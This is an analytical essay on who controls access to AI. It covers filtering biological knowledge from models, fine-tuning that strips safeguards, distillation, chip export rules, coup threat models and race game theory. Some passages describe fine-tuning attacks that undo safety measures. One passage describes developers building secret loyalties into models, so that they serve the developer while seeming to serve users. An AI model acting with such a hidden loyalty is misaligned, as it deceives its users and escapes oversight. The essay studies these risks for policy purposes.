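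The researchers tested the models with a standard set of exam questions on biology that is relevant to weapons but harmless in itself. But a model could score 46 per cent by always choosing the longest of the four answers, when random guessing should score 25. So the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model couldn't compare the options. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably drop.

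The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of the filtered-out material. This ran for as many as 10,000 training steps and took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid the added safeguards but did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models. A clinic that adapts a filtered model to its own work is therefore unlikely to make it dangerous by accident.

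Filtering leaves a large gap, though, because a filtered model could still answer correctly when the researchers gave it a passage containing the answer. They point out that someone who can find the right passage may not need the model much. Another safeguard, which scrambles a model's processing of harmful topics, prevented this, but nothing they tested withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. The models were also small, and knowing facts for an exam is far from being able to make a weapon. So the study supports filtering as one layer of protection for open-weight models, but it can't show how well filtering would work on a model as capable as those of late 2026.

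A developer can use filtering to back a promise about biological weapons, because the dangerous knowledge is fairly narrow and very few people need it. A nurse loses nothing if the model can't explain how to make a virus spread more easily. Filtering can't back a similar promise about war, because armies also want general abilities that civilians need. In August 2025, according to McFaul and Bresnick, a PLA unit asked for a DeepSeek system that would translate, extract key information, answer questions, write documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Clinics need most of those abilities too, so a developer who filtered them out would have nothing worth sharing. The army already has most of the specifically military knowledge, such as manuals, maps and intelligence reports, and can supply it to the model itself, as the ChatBIT team did.

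### What a host can see and stop

With hosted access, the supplier can refuse to open an account for the army. If soldiers borrow a clinic's account, the supplier may notice requests to translate intercepted radio messages, and it can block them or close the account. But a harmless-looking translation could still end up in a target file without the supplier knowing.

Hosts sometimes withdraw services from armed forces. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, but only after the Guardian reported that Israeli military intelligence was keeping recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft said that it had not looked at the customer's stored data and had relied on the newspaper's reporting and its own business records.

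Anyone relying on a host's promise should ask where the model runs. If an army runs the model on its own classified network, the supplier may see none of the requests, even if the contract describes the arrangement as a service.

Hosting allows finer control than just granting or refusing access. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a host could filter dual-use knowledge out of the model and keep it in a separate database, which the model would consult only for trusted users. A vaccine laboratory could then get help that an anonymous customer couldn't, though someone would still have to decide which users to trust.

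Developers can also copy some of a hosted model's ability through distillation, in which they train one model on the answers of another. A customer with enough accounts can do this without access to the hosted model's weights. McFaul and Bresnick note reports that DeepSeek and other leading Chinese developers did this with American models. If they did, some of the ability that American companies offered only through hosted models is now in files that anyone can download.

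### How long a restriction lasts

A restriction on a hosted model works only until someone publishes an equally good open-weight model. In the most recent measurement, from October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months in the same field, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

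The measured gap in general ability is shorter. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months between January and May 2026, and had earlier found about three. These figures probably understate the gap a little. *How far behind are open models?* puts it at four to six months on tests whose questions are public, but eight to ten months on private tests, probably because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen.

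The average lag can also mislead someone deciding whether to restrict a model. OpenAI's GPT-5, a hosted model released on 7 August 2025, scores 150 on Epoch AI's index of general ability. On 20 April 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2.6, which scores 151.6. By that comparison, keeping GPT-5 closed delayed the open release of its level of ability by eight and a half months, about twice the average lag.

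The discrepancy comes from how people usually calculate the lag. The usual method, described in *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), is to start from the open model and look back to the first closed model that was at least as good. Kimi K2.6 scores slightly higher than GPT-5, so GPT-5 doesn't count, and the comparison is with a later, stronger model such as Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, which gives a lag of five months. But a restriction starts on the day the closed model comes out, so eight and a half months is the better figure for this purpose. That figure is still rough, because the margins of error on these scores are several points wide. Kimi K2.5, which came out in January and scores 148.2, may already have been as good as GPT-5, in which case the restriction lasted less than six months.

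Suppose a developer finishes a model on 5 December 2026 that has a new ability to break into software, and offers it only to vetted customers. If the October lag holds, an open-weight model will be able to do the same in June or early July 2027. The delay is valuable if software companies use it to find and fix their flaws and their customers install the fixes. Both need to act quickly, because Epoch AI reported in late October that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each.

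A half-year delay is much less useful for keeping AI out of war, since an army can wait. The clinics also have to wait if they can't use the hosted version because of its price, a poor internet connection or their government's politics.

The lag also depends on companies that the restricting developer doesn't control. Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models, and a US ban on publishing weights wouldn't bind them. But they could choose to stop publishing weights. Meta, known for its open Llama models, offered Muse Spark only as a hosted service in April 2026, and Alibaba did the same with Qwen 3.6 Plus. If Z.ai and Moonshot followed, a restriction could remain effective for years.

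Developers can use the lag to share more than they do now. Once a rival has published an open-weight model as good as one of their older hosted models, keeping the older one closed protects almost nobody. They could promise to publish each model's weights at that point, after checking that it has no dangerous ability that the rival's model lacks. The clinics would then get models several months old that no one could take away.

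### Computing power and the rules on chips

Weights are of little use to the clinics without computers to run them on. If the supplier sells chips to the government, the government can train or run any model it likes, and the supplier sees very little of how the chips are used after delivery. If the supplier rents out chips in its own data centre, it knows who pays and how much computing they use, and it can cut off service. But it may not know what the customer is computing or on whose behalf.

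The United States dominates the design of advanced AI chips and has restricted their sale to China since 2022. It changed its rules twice in 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) has let the Commerce Department consider exports to China of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case since January, instead of presuming it would refuse them. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military use and that no military user will get remote access to them. It must also list the remote users in China and several other countries. Total shipments of a product to China may not exceed half the amount sold in the United States.

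The second change covers renting chips. A Chinese company that couldn't buy a chip could often rent one in Malaysia or elsewhere. Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere that they know will provide a significant amount of computing to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. This is the main provision of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt.

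Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure of chip power in US export rules. An H200 counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 H200s. That is plenty to run a model for a network of clinics but far too few to train a leading model.

The same rule requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the US government thinks chips sent there are especially likely to end up elsewhere. The best-known suspect is Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents computing power to Chinese customers. Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Singapore has investigated the company over possible false declarations about servers sent to Malaysia,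 and that Malaysia is looking into whether anyone re-exported chips from there. Some senators want the Commerce Department to track chips after export, which would need technical checks that sellers mostly don't do now.

The November rule also formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have set up worldwide licensing for chips but which the government never enforced. This removed the export category for model weights, so US controls now focus on chips and leave weights largely unrestricted.

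### Whether chip controls keep AI out of war

McFaul and Bresnick think that limiting chips holds back China's armed forces. The PLA uses models from civilian companies, and many of those companies trained their models on American-designed chips, so slowing the companies should slow the PLA. The PLA has also tried to get the chips directly. In May 2025, one of its laboratories asked for sixteen of Nvidia's export-controlled H100 chips to use with DeepSeek and Qwen models. Reuters found 35 patent applications from military-linked Chinese universities in the previous two years that mentioned Nvidia's A100 chip, and 15 that mentioned Huawei's alternative. Nobody outside China can tell how many of the A100s arrived before the ban. Nvidia, which wants to sell chips in China, says the country has enough domestic chips for all its military needs.

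The exporter's certificate has an obvious weakness, because a civilian company can buy chips, truthfully say that it has no military customers, and then train a model and publish weights that the PLA can download. Under a little-noticed condition in the January rule, if the buyer rents out the chips, neither it nor its customers may transfer weights trained on them to anyone not named on the licence unless the US government agrees. Read literally, that would stop a Chinese company that rents H200s from publishing an open-weight model trained on them. This would close one route to military use, but it would also keep clinics from downloading the model.

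Some military AI needs so little computing power that no limit on data centres would stop it. Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, argue that the United States wrongly treats the amount of computing behind a model as a measure of its danger. They point out that Ukraine uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on chips around a fourteenth as powerful as an H200. They also describe a Chinese collection of labelled images for training a model to find the radars and missile launchers on American and allied destroyers.

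Gupta and Reddie are right that chip controls do little about self-steering drones and target recognition, but that doesn't make them useless. The controls make it slower and more expensive for China to use AI to plan campaigns, break into networks and read huge volumes of intelligence, which all benefit from large models.

The controls also apply to only one side. The January rule refers to "the need to maintain the United States' technological superiority", and the Pentagon can use the chips that the PLA is not allowed to have. A government can have good reasons for wanting that advantage, but the controls don't prove that it is keeping AI out of war or rivalry.

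That rivalry also disadvantages countries outside it. The licence requirement for Brazil and the four Asian countries does not apply to chips going to American companies there, as long as the exporter reports them. An American company can therefore build a data centre in Brazil without the US government permission that a Brazilian competitor would need. The rule may well reduce smuggling, but it also pushes these countries towards renting chips from American owners.

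### Sharing benefits without the technology

The supplier could keep its models and chips and give the clinics money, a diagnostic service or a new drug that AI helped to discover. A malaria drug has little military use. A government that saves money on health can spend it on weapons, but that is true of all aid. Benefits like these fit a ban on military use more easily than anything else the supplier could share. They also leave the recipient with the least control, because it can't carry on alone if the supplier stops.

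Companies can make their giving more dependable by promising it before they have anything to give. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposed that AI companies sign a binding commitment to donate part of any extraordinarily large profits. Signing costs little at first, because a company doesn't expect to earn that much soon and may never do so. If the commitment took effect only when profits passed 1 per cent of the world's economic output, a company would owe nothing until it made more than a trillion dollars a year. No company has ever earned close to that much, and by then it might be powerful enough to renegotiate the commitment.

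OpenAI's history gives some reason to worry about that. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and reserved everything beyond the cap for the non-profit that controlled it. In October 2025, when profits on that scale no longer seemed far-fetched, it dropped the cap and gave the non-profit a stake of about 26 per cent instead. Although the stake has value now and may turn out to be worth more to the public than the cap would have been, the original promise lasted only six years.

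Researchers on international benefit sharing often use the term more broadly than it is used here. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), Claire Dennis and colleagues include access to AI systems, resources such as computing power, and shares of the financial proceeds. They also distinguish reasons for sharing, including economic development, countries' wish to control their own technology, and the sharing country's foreign policy. These reasons matter to whoever drafts the promise, because cash can help a country develop but does little to meet its wish to run its own systems, and benefits that serve the giver's foreign policy may stop when that policy changes.

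Governments have so far agreed only to voluntary schemes. Ninety-one countries and international organisations endorsed a declaration at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* describes the accompanying projects, which include a charter on spreading access to basic AI tools and a shared collection of AI uses that other countries can copy. None of these projects requires anyone to provide models, chips or money.

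The $3 billion fund that Guterres proposed at the same summit amounts to about 45 cents for each person in developing countries. If the fund spent everything on chips at $30,000 each, it could buy 100,000, with nothing left for buildings, electricity or people who know how to use them. It would do more good if it spent most of the money on its other aims, which are skills and data, and on shared computing centres that run existing open-weight models. Even then, it would depend on chip export rules. If it helped a public university in Indonesia or Brazil buy its own advanced chips, the exporter would first need a US licence.

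## Judging whether wide access prevents domination

If a public university in Brazil needs a licence from Washington to get chips, it depends on officials whom Brazilians never elected and can't remove. A newspaper that relies on one company's model is in a similar position. Spreading AI so widely that nobody has to ask permission is the obvious remedy for such domination, though it works better against some forms than others and also gives new abilities to people who want to do harm.

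### How wide access could protect people

A general who plans a coup needs soldiers who will obey, and a president who cancels an election needs officials who will go along with it. These people can refuse, and their refusal has sometimes ended the attempt. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this protection by doing the soldiers' and officials' work.

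They worry about three situations in particular. A head of state could replace people with AI systems loyal to that one leader. A developer could build a secret loyalty into a model, so that it serves the developer while seeming to serve its users. And a few people could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

Wide access helps most with the risk that one group alone will have advanced AI. If courts, legislators and rival companies have AI about as good as that group's, they have a chance to notice a plot and resist it. Davidson and colleagues want developers to share strong capabilities with several parties that can check one another, which doesn't require publishing any weights.

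Wide access offers much less protection against a loyal robot army. Opposition politicians who have the same chatbot as the president can't stop armed machines that take orders only from the president. Publishing a model's weights at least lets outsiders look for secret loyalties, though nobody has a reliable way to find a well-hidden one.

Users also have some power over a supplier if they can leave. A company that cuts off a newspaper over a hostile article loses little if the newspaper has nowhere else to go, but it loses a customer if the newspaper can switch to a comparable model. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) add a technical reason for variety, which is that when many applications rely on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit all of them, much as worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

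Vitalik Buterin (2025), co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues in *d/acc* that decentralised and democratic societies do best when defence is easy. When attack is easy, he expects a war of all against all that ends in rule by the strongest. He therefore wants people to speed up technologies that protect everyone without putting anyone in charge. In his example, set in 2042, people carry pocket devices that detect a new virus in the air, most buildings filter their air, and any modern medical facility can make a vaccine from published instructions. The outbreak dies out within two months, even though only about 60 per cent of people follow the basic advice.

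Buterin distrusts central control partly because the people in control may cause a disaster themselves. He thinks armed forces are the most likely source of a catastrophe with superintelligent AI, and notes that governments normally exempt them from safety rules.

His argument supports less openness than it may seem to. He criticises people who want to decentralise AI without asking whether the technology favours defence, because where attack is easy, somebody can pose as everyone's protector and stay in power permanently. Unlike an air filter, which is useful for protection and nearly useless for attack, a general-purpose AI model is useful for both, so releasing one isn't automatically a defensive act.

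### Why equal access can still leave people unequal

The case against wide access starts with the harm a few people could do. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that terrorists and other malicious groups should never get AI that could help them carry out catastrophic attacks. Governments would track advanced chips, companies would guard model weights against theft, and developers would build in safeguards against misuse.

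They also rely on rival states, rather than wide access, to stop one state from dominating others with AI. They expect that rivals would sabotage such a project with cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres. Only a handful of states could do that, so a small country would have to hope that one of them shared its interests. The threat of sabotage also wouldn't protect citizens from their own government.

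Access also doesn't make people equal if one side has far more of the other resources. Suppose a government and a newspaper download the same open-weight model, and each running copy needs eight chips. The government has 100,000 chips and can run 12,500 copies at once, while the newspaper has eight chips and can run one. The government can also feed its copies tax records and phone data that the newspaper will never see. If both later download a better model, the government may gain more because it has more chips and data to use with the model.

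A forum post, *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* (2025), objects to Buterin's argument by comparing AI models to solar panels. Small groups can buy and use solar panels, but only a large organisation can manufacture them. Similarly, small groups can run AI models, but few can train the best ones. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. He estimated that a leading training run in 2030 could need hundreds of billions of dollars of investment and five gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people. No university or start-up could pay for that, so wide access to the best models would depend on a few rich companies continuing to publish them.

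Still, one copy of the model may be enough for the newspaper to find a suspicious contract in a leaked archive, and a hundred more would only find it sooner. Access to an equally capable model helps the weaker side most with tasks like this, where a modest amount of work is enough, and least where the winner is whoever can do more work.

### The offence-defence balance

The danger of arming attackers depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how easy attacking is compared with defending. People often express it as a ratio of costs. If an attacker has to spend $3 million to beat a defender who spent $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1.

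Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) show in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* that the ratio can change when both sides spend more. A wall along half a border does little to stop an attacker, who can go around it. Doubling the defender's budget completes the wall and makes it much more than twice as useful, even if the attacker's budget also doubles.

They apply the same idea to software. An attacker wants flaws that the defender doesn't know about, called zero days. Suppose a program has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D, both at random. For each flaw the attacker finds, the chance that the defender has found it too is D/N. So the attacker is left with A × (1 − D/N) usable flaws on average. The table applies this formula to a program with 100 flaws. In the last column, the attacker puts in five times the defender's effort but can't find more than the 100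 flaws that exist.

| Flaws the defender finds | Usable flaws if the attacker makes an equal effort | Usable flaws if the attacker makes five times the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 45 |
| 20 | 16 | 80 |
| 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

If an attacker and a defender put equal effort into finding software flaws, the attacker at first gains as both improve, because each finds flaws that the other misses. Once each finds more than half of the flaws, the attacker loses ground, because the defender leaves fewer to exploit. So if better AI makes everyone better at finding flaws, it could easily make software less safe for a while and then much safer.

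The last column is closer to the position of a small hospital facing a well-equipped criminal group. The hospital goes through a much worse period before things improve. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which deals with organisations whose security lags behind, notes that there are already more flaws than attackers can exploit. Some hospitals have probably been safe only because nobody had time to attack them, and AI gives attackers more time.

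If both sides use the same AI, they will tend to find the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that this favours the defender, because an attacker can't use a flaw that the defender has also found. This is a good argument for giving defenders at least the models that attackers have. A model that only one side has is more dangerous, since that side may use it to find flaws that nobody else would.

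The formula also assumes that no new flaws appear, although programmers and AI systems add new code every day. It treats a flaw as harmless as soon as the defender finds it. If both sides find all 100 flaws and the defender repairs only 5, the attacker can still use 95, but the formula gives zero.

In some fields, defenders may never catch up. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defence follows the same pattern, though defence against drone swarms might. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that even a very capable model might not easily find cures for toxic agents that a somewhat weaker model helped develop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. This is only one study, but it is some reason to treat biological capabilities more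 strictly than most others.

The balance between attack and defence also varies within a society, depending on who is attacking whom and what they want. Banks might hold off hackers easily in a country where dissidents have no defence against the police. A government that can stop every cyberattack is safer from foreign domination, and it may also be harder for its own citizens to remove. Anyone who says AI "favours defence" should therefore specify whose defence they mean.

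### Preparing for dangerous abilities to spread

A third group accepts that dangerous abilities will spread and wants society to prepare. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argued that controlling which AI systems exist and who gets them becomes harder as the number of developers grows, and that such control blocks good uses along with bad ones. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to concentrate on resilience, the ability to take a shock and keep working.

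In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan describe defenses against biological attacks and cyberattacks. A bioterrorist needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials. For cybersecurity, they propose AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids, and rewards for people who report flaws. These measures help whether the attacker used an open model, a closed one or no AI at all. They also create no new gatekeeper, because nobody has to decide who may have a model.

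Narayanan and Kapoor count open model releases as a form of resilience too, because they keep power from concentrating. But they admit that open releases would make a superintelligent AI harder to control, if one appeared. They advise governments to encourage such releases cautiously and be ready to change course. Changing course would be hard after a model's weights are released, because nobody can recall them.

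Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, gives restriction a larger but temporary role. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she observes that the first model to reach a given level of ability is extremely expensive, but matching it quickly becomes cheap. Within a couple of years, something that needed a world-class computing cluster may run on a gaming computer. Keeping a given ability away from everyone forever would therefore require ever more intrusive surveillance. She calls the time between an ability's first appearance and its general spread an "adaptation buffer", and wants governments and companies to use it to strengthen defences. Developers can lengthen the buffer by holding back their newest models for a while, and researchers can lengthen it by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier.

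Toner acknowledges that the buffer may be too short, especially if several threats arrive at once. She also limits her argument to misuse by people such as terrorists, who need a certain level of ability and don't care whether somebody else has more. But a state that wants to dominate others often needs to be ahead of them, so a country that has prepared for last year's hacking tools may still be helpless against whoever has this year's. Toner thinks chip controls are much more realistic for limiting who can build the most advanced models than for stopping terrorists.

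### What happened to the flaws AI found in 2026

Project Glasswing is an attempt to use an adaptation buffer. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic began giving selected companies and open-source projects access to its Mythos model so they could look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also reports some of the flaws directly to open-source projects and lists them in a public ledger.

The ledger lists far more flaws found than fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings, of which 217 were marked "fixed". Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that Anthropic had passed another 4,866 to maintainers, the people who look after the software. By those figures, maintainers had fixed about 4 per cent of the flaws they knew about. Since September, Anthropic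 had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes to the ledger. At that pace, maintainers would need more than fifty years to fix the 4,866.

The true position is probably better than this. VulnCheck sells information about software flaws and openly criticizes the project, and maintainers may have fixed flaws that the ledger doesn't yet show as fixed. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German review of the same figures, argues that only part of VulnCheck's criticism is valid, because the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products. Those private fixes matter for domination, though, because big companies can pay engineers to repair what AI finds, while many open-source projects rely on volunteers.

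Not all of the findings need fixing. The maintainers of curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, had to read 34 published reports about it and decided that 19 didn't describe security flaws. VulnCheck also found that Anthropic had marked 1,654 findings as duplicates, nearly eight times as many as were fixed.

VulnCheck knows of attacks on only two of the 442 flaws whose public catalogue entries credit Anthropic. This is mildly reassuring, but it reveals little about flaws that attackers find with their own AI and keep secret.

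These figures weaken the claim in *AI as Normal Technology* that automated flaw-finding tends to favour defenders. The claim was based on older tools, such as programs that feed software odd inputs until something breaks, which were free to everyone and helped defenders more. But an attacker needs only one working flaw and can use it the same day, while a defender has to check the report, write a repair, test it and persuade users to install it. Kapoor and Narayanan conceded in May 2026 that attackers don't have to go through slow organisational change. They called Glasswing important but insufficient, and blamed governments for investing too little in resilience.

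Toner's approach depends on speed, and time has nearly run out for Mythos. If the October figure of a six-to-seven-month lag in cybersecurity applies to Mythos, models that anyone can download should have caught up with its April abilities by early November, when thousands of reported flaws were still unrepaired. Anthropic's restriction gave defenders time, and the large partners probably used it well. The others lacked people to make repairs, and giving them a model that is better at finding flaws would only add to their backlog. A developer that wants to protect weaker users should pay for repairs as well as the search, or have its model write and test a repair for each flaw before reporting it.

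### Sharing AI to get ahead of a rival

So far the supplier's motive hasn't mattered much, but a government may share AI to win the same competition that Leo XIV wants to free AI from.

The United States openly promotes AI exports as a way to stay dominant. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a programme to export American AI in complete packages, including chips, cloud services, models, security and applications for fields such as health and farming. American companies form groups to offer the packages, and the government can support them with loans and diplomacy. The order's aims include "continued technological dominance" and reducing other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries. A country that accepts a package may get better hospitals, but all the parts of its system come from companies under US law, which makes switching to another supplier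 expensive.

China, by contrast, mainly offers open-weight models such as DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, which give it much of its influence. The Chinese government promotes open-source AI abroad, and China gains when engineers in Nairobi or Jakarta learn to build on Chinese models. But foreign policy doesn't explain every release. Chinese companies also publish weights to attract developers, and Alibaba has started to keep some models to itself when that suits it better.

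Those models can also carry Chinese censorship. DeepSeek's R1 avoided questions about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre or gave official answers. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version that it had retrained to answer such questions. It could do that only because it had the weights. An open release therefore gives the supplier influence that a skilled user can remove, though a clinic with no engineers may never notice it.

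This rivalry has widened access. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encourages open models partly for their "geostrategic value", and OpenAI released its gpt-oss models the following month, after Chinese models had become popular with developers. A country that both powers want as a customer can bargain with them, which is much better than depending on one. This benefit lasts only while the powers compete, and it reaches only countries that either side wants to win over.

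Three days after Trump signed the export order, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai, to help spread AI to developing countries. In Shanghai a year later, Guterres called WAICO the natural development of an initiative President Xi launched in 2023. He also said more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres for a separate UN-supported network that will help developing countries build AI skills.

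An international body could protect its members from domination by any one supplier, including China, but only if its rules let the members overrule the host country. A developing country considering WAICO should ask whether it would have a vote on who receives models and computing power, and whether China would have to keep supplying members that criticise it.

Both powers did endorse the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi, as did Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel. They could all agree because the access provisions did not oblige them to do anything. The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times in about two pages. Its endorsers "take note" of a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which they describe as voluntary and non-binding, and support open-source applications "where appropriate".

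The declaration still has some use because it commits the United States and China on paper to the view that all countries should be able to develop and use AI, and a country that loses access can quote it back to them. But it has no provision for a supplier withdrawing access, and it doesn't mention military use. A government could comply fully while rewarding its allies with AI exports and using the same models in its military.

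### Who can cut off whom

Since almost every supplier now says that it wants AI to be accessible, the number of users or downloads is a poor measure of whether access prevents domination. It is more useful to ask who can cut off whom. For any offer of AI, somebody assessing it can find out:

- who can stop the service, and under which country's law;
- how long the users could carry on without it;
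- whether they could appeal to someone the supplier doesn't control;
- whether they could do anything to the supplier in return.

In July 2025, the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. Microsoft, an American company, then suspended Nayara's email and other services, even though India had not joined the sanctions. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. Nayara had somewhere to appeal because Microsoft does a lot of business in India. A firm in a smaller market might have waited much longer.

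AI companies already restrict who can use their models. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies that are more than half owned by Chinese entities, wherever they operate. Anthropic cited national security, and someone who wants to keep AI from the Chinese military may well approve. But the barred companies had no say in the decision, and a Chinese-owned subsidiary in Singapore that made school software would lose access too.

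A country that runs an open-weight model on its own chips does best on the first two questions, though it still relies on others for new models and spare parts. Most countries have no good answer to the last question. China can respond to chip controls by restricting rare earths, so it and the United States each have a reason for restraint. Kenya can't threaten either of them, but it could improve its position by sharing a data centre with its neighbours or by buying from two suppliers that answer to different governments.

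Some off switches for AI may be worth having, if nobody can use them against a particular victim. Buterin, who argues for decentralisation, describes one as a last resort against dangerous AI. Industrial AI chips would run only if three international bodies, at least one of them unconnected to the military, signed a fresh approval every week. Each approval would cover all such chips at once, so the bodies couldn't use the switch to punish one country, although a pause would do more harm to countries that depend on AI. Belfield proposes nearly the opposite, an agreement under which only countries that accept international safeguards could import the most advanced chips. That would give more control over a reckless state, but also more opportunity to abuse that control.

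The same question applies inside a country, where it matters who can cut off the government's use of AI. If a president orders the police's AI systems to arrest legislators, every citizen having a chatbot doesn't help much. It would help if the systems also needed a court's approval, or if the engineers who run them could lawfully refuse.

A health ministry can check a supplier's claims itself by disconnecting the foreign service for a day, with doctors standing by, and seeing which clinics stop working.

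## Working out who gains by breaking the promise

A government that gives up military AI can't easily tell whether its rivals have done the same, and it may lose badly if they haven't. Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. It can show what has to be true for a government to do better by keeping its promise than by breaking it, but it can't predict whether a particular government will cheat.

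### When keeping the promise pays

Suppose two rival states promise not to use AI for weapons. Every year, each state either keeps the promise or breaks it. The payoffs in the table are invented, and higher numbers are better.

| | B keeps the promise | B breaks the promise |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the promise | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| A breaks the promise | A gets 5, B gets 0 | 1 each |

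If they play only once, both will break the promise. A does better by breaking it whether B keeps it (5 instead of 3) or breaks it (1 instead of 0). B reasons the same way, so they get 1 each instead of the 3 each they would have got by keeping it.

If they play every year, a victim can retaliate. Suppose each state keeps the promise until the other breaks it, and then never cooperates again. Let d be the weight a state puts on next year compared with this year, so that with d = 0.5 a point next year counts for half a point now. Keeping the promise for good is worth 3 + 3d + 3d² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − d). Breaking it brings 5 now and 1 in every later year, or 5 + d/(1 − d). Keeping it is at least as good if

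3/(1 − d) ≥ 5 + d/(1 − d), which simplifies to d ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

If the prize for a lone breaker rises from 5 to 20, the threshold becomes (20 − 3)/(20 − 1), or about 0.89. A leader who has a one-in-five chance of losing office each year, and doesn't care what happens after that loss, puts a weight of at most 0.8 on next year. That leader might keep the promise when the prize is 5 but would break it when the prize is 20.

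Slow detection has a similar effect. If B needs four years to notice that A is cheating, A collects 5 in each of those years before the punishment starts, and the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.84.

All this assumes that the victim can still punish the cheat. Suppose instead that breaking the promise gives A a decisive strategic advantage, so that B can never retaliate and A gets 5 in the first year and more than 3 in every later year. Keeping the promise would bring A only 3 a year. Breaking it is therefore better in every year, and no value of d is high enough to make A keep it.

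There is again a threshold if victory is worth less or is less certain. If other countries refuse to trade with the winner and it keeps only 2 a year, a weight of 0.67 is enough. The same weight is enough if the winner would keep 5 a year but has only a one-in-four chance of winning for good, and both states otherwise drop to 1 a year. If that chance is above one-half, there is again no threshold. So leaders' beliefs about whether a decisive lead is possible may matter more than their patience.

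### A race with more teams

Competitors can also reduce safety by degrees. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

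Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is worth no more to a team than a disaster.

Armstrong and his co-authors look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing only its own. In one case, n teams know nobody's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win. But it would have won one time in n anyway, and those wins are now riskier. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(e × n). If that exceeds 1, the teams choose full safety.

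The table gives the risk of disaster that their formulas produce for μ = 2 and e = 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than corner-cutting. At μ = 10, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3 to 0.5 per cent, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is less likely to come first among five. Less enmity always lowers the risk, and halving it cuts the risk from 60 to 20 per cent for five teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own.

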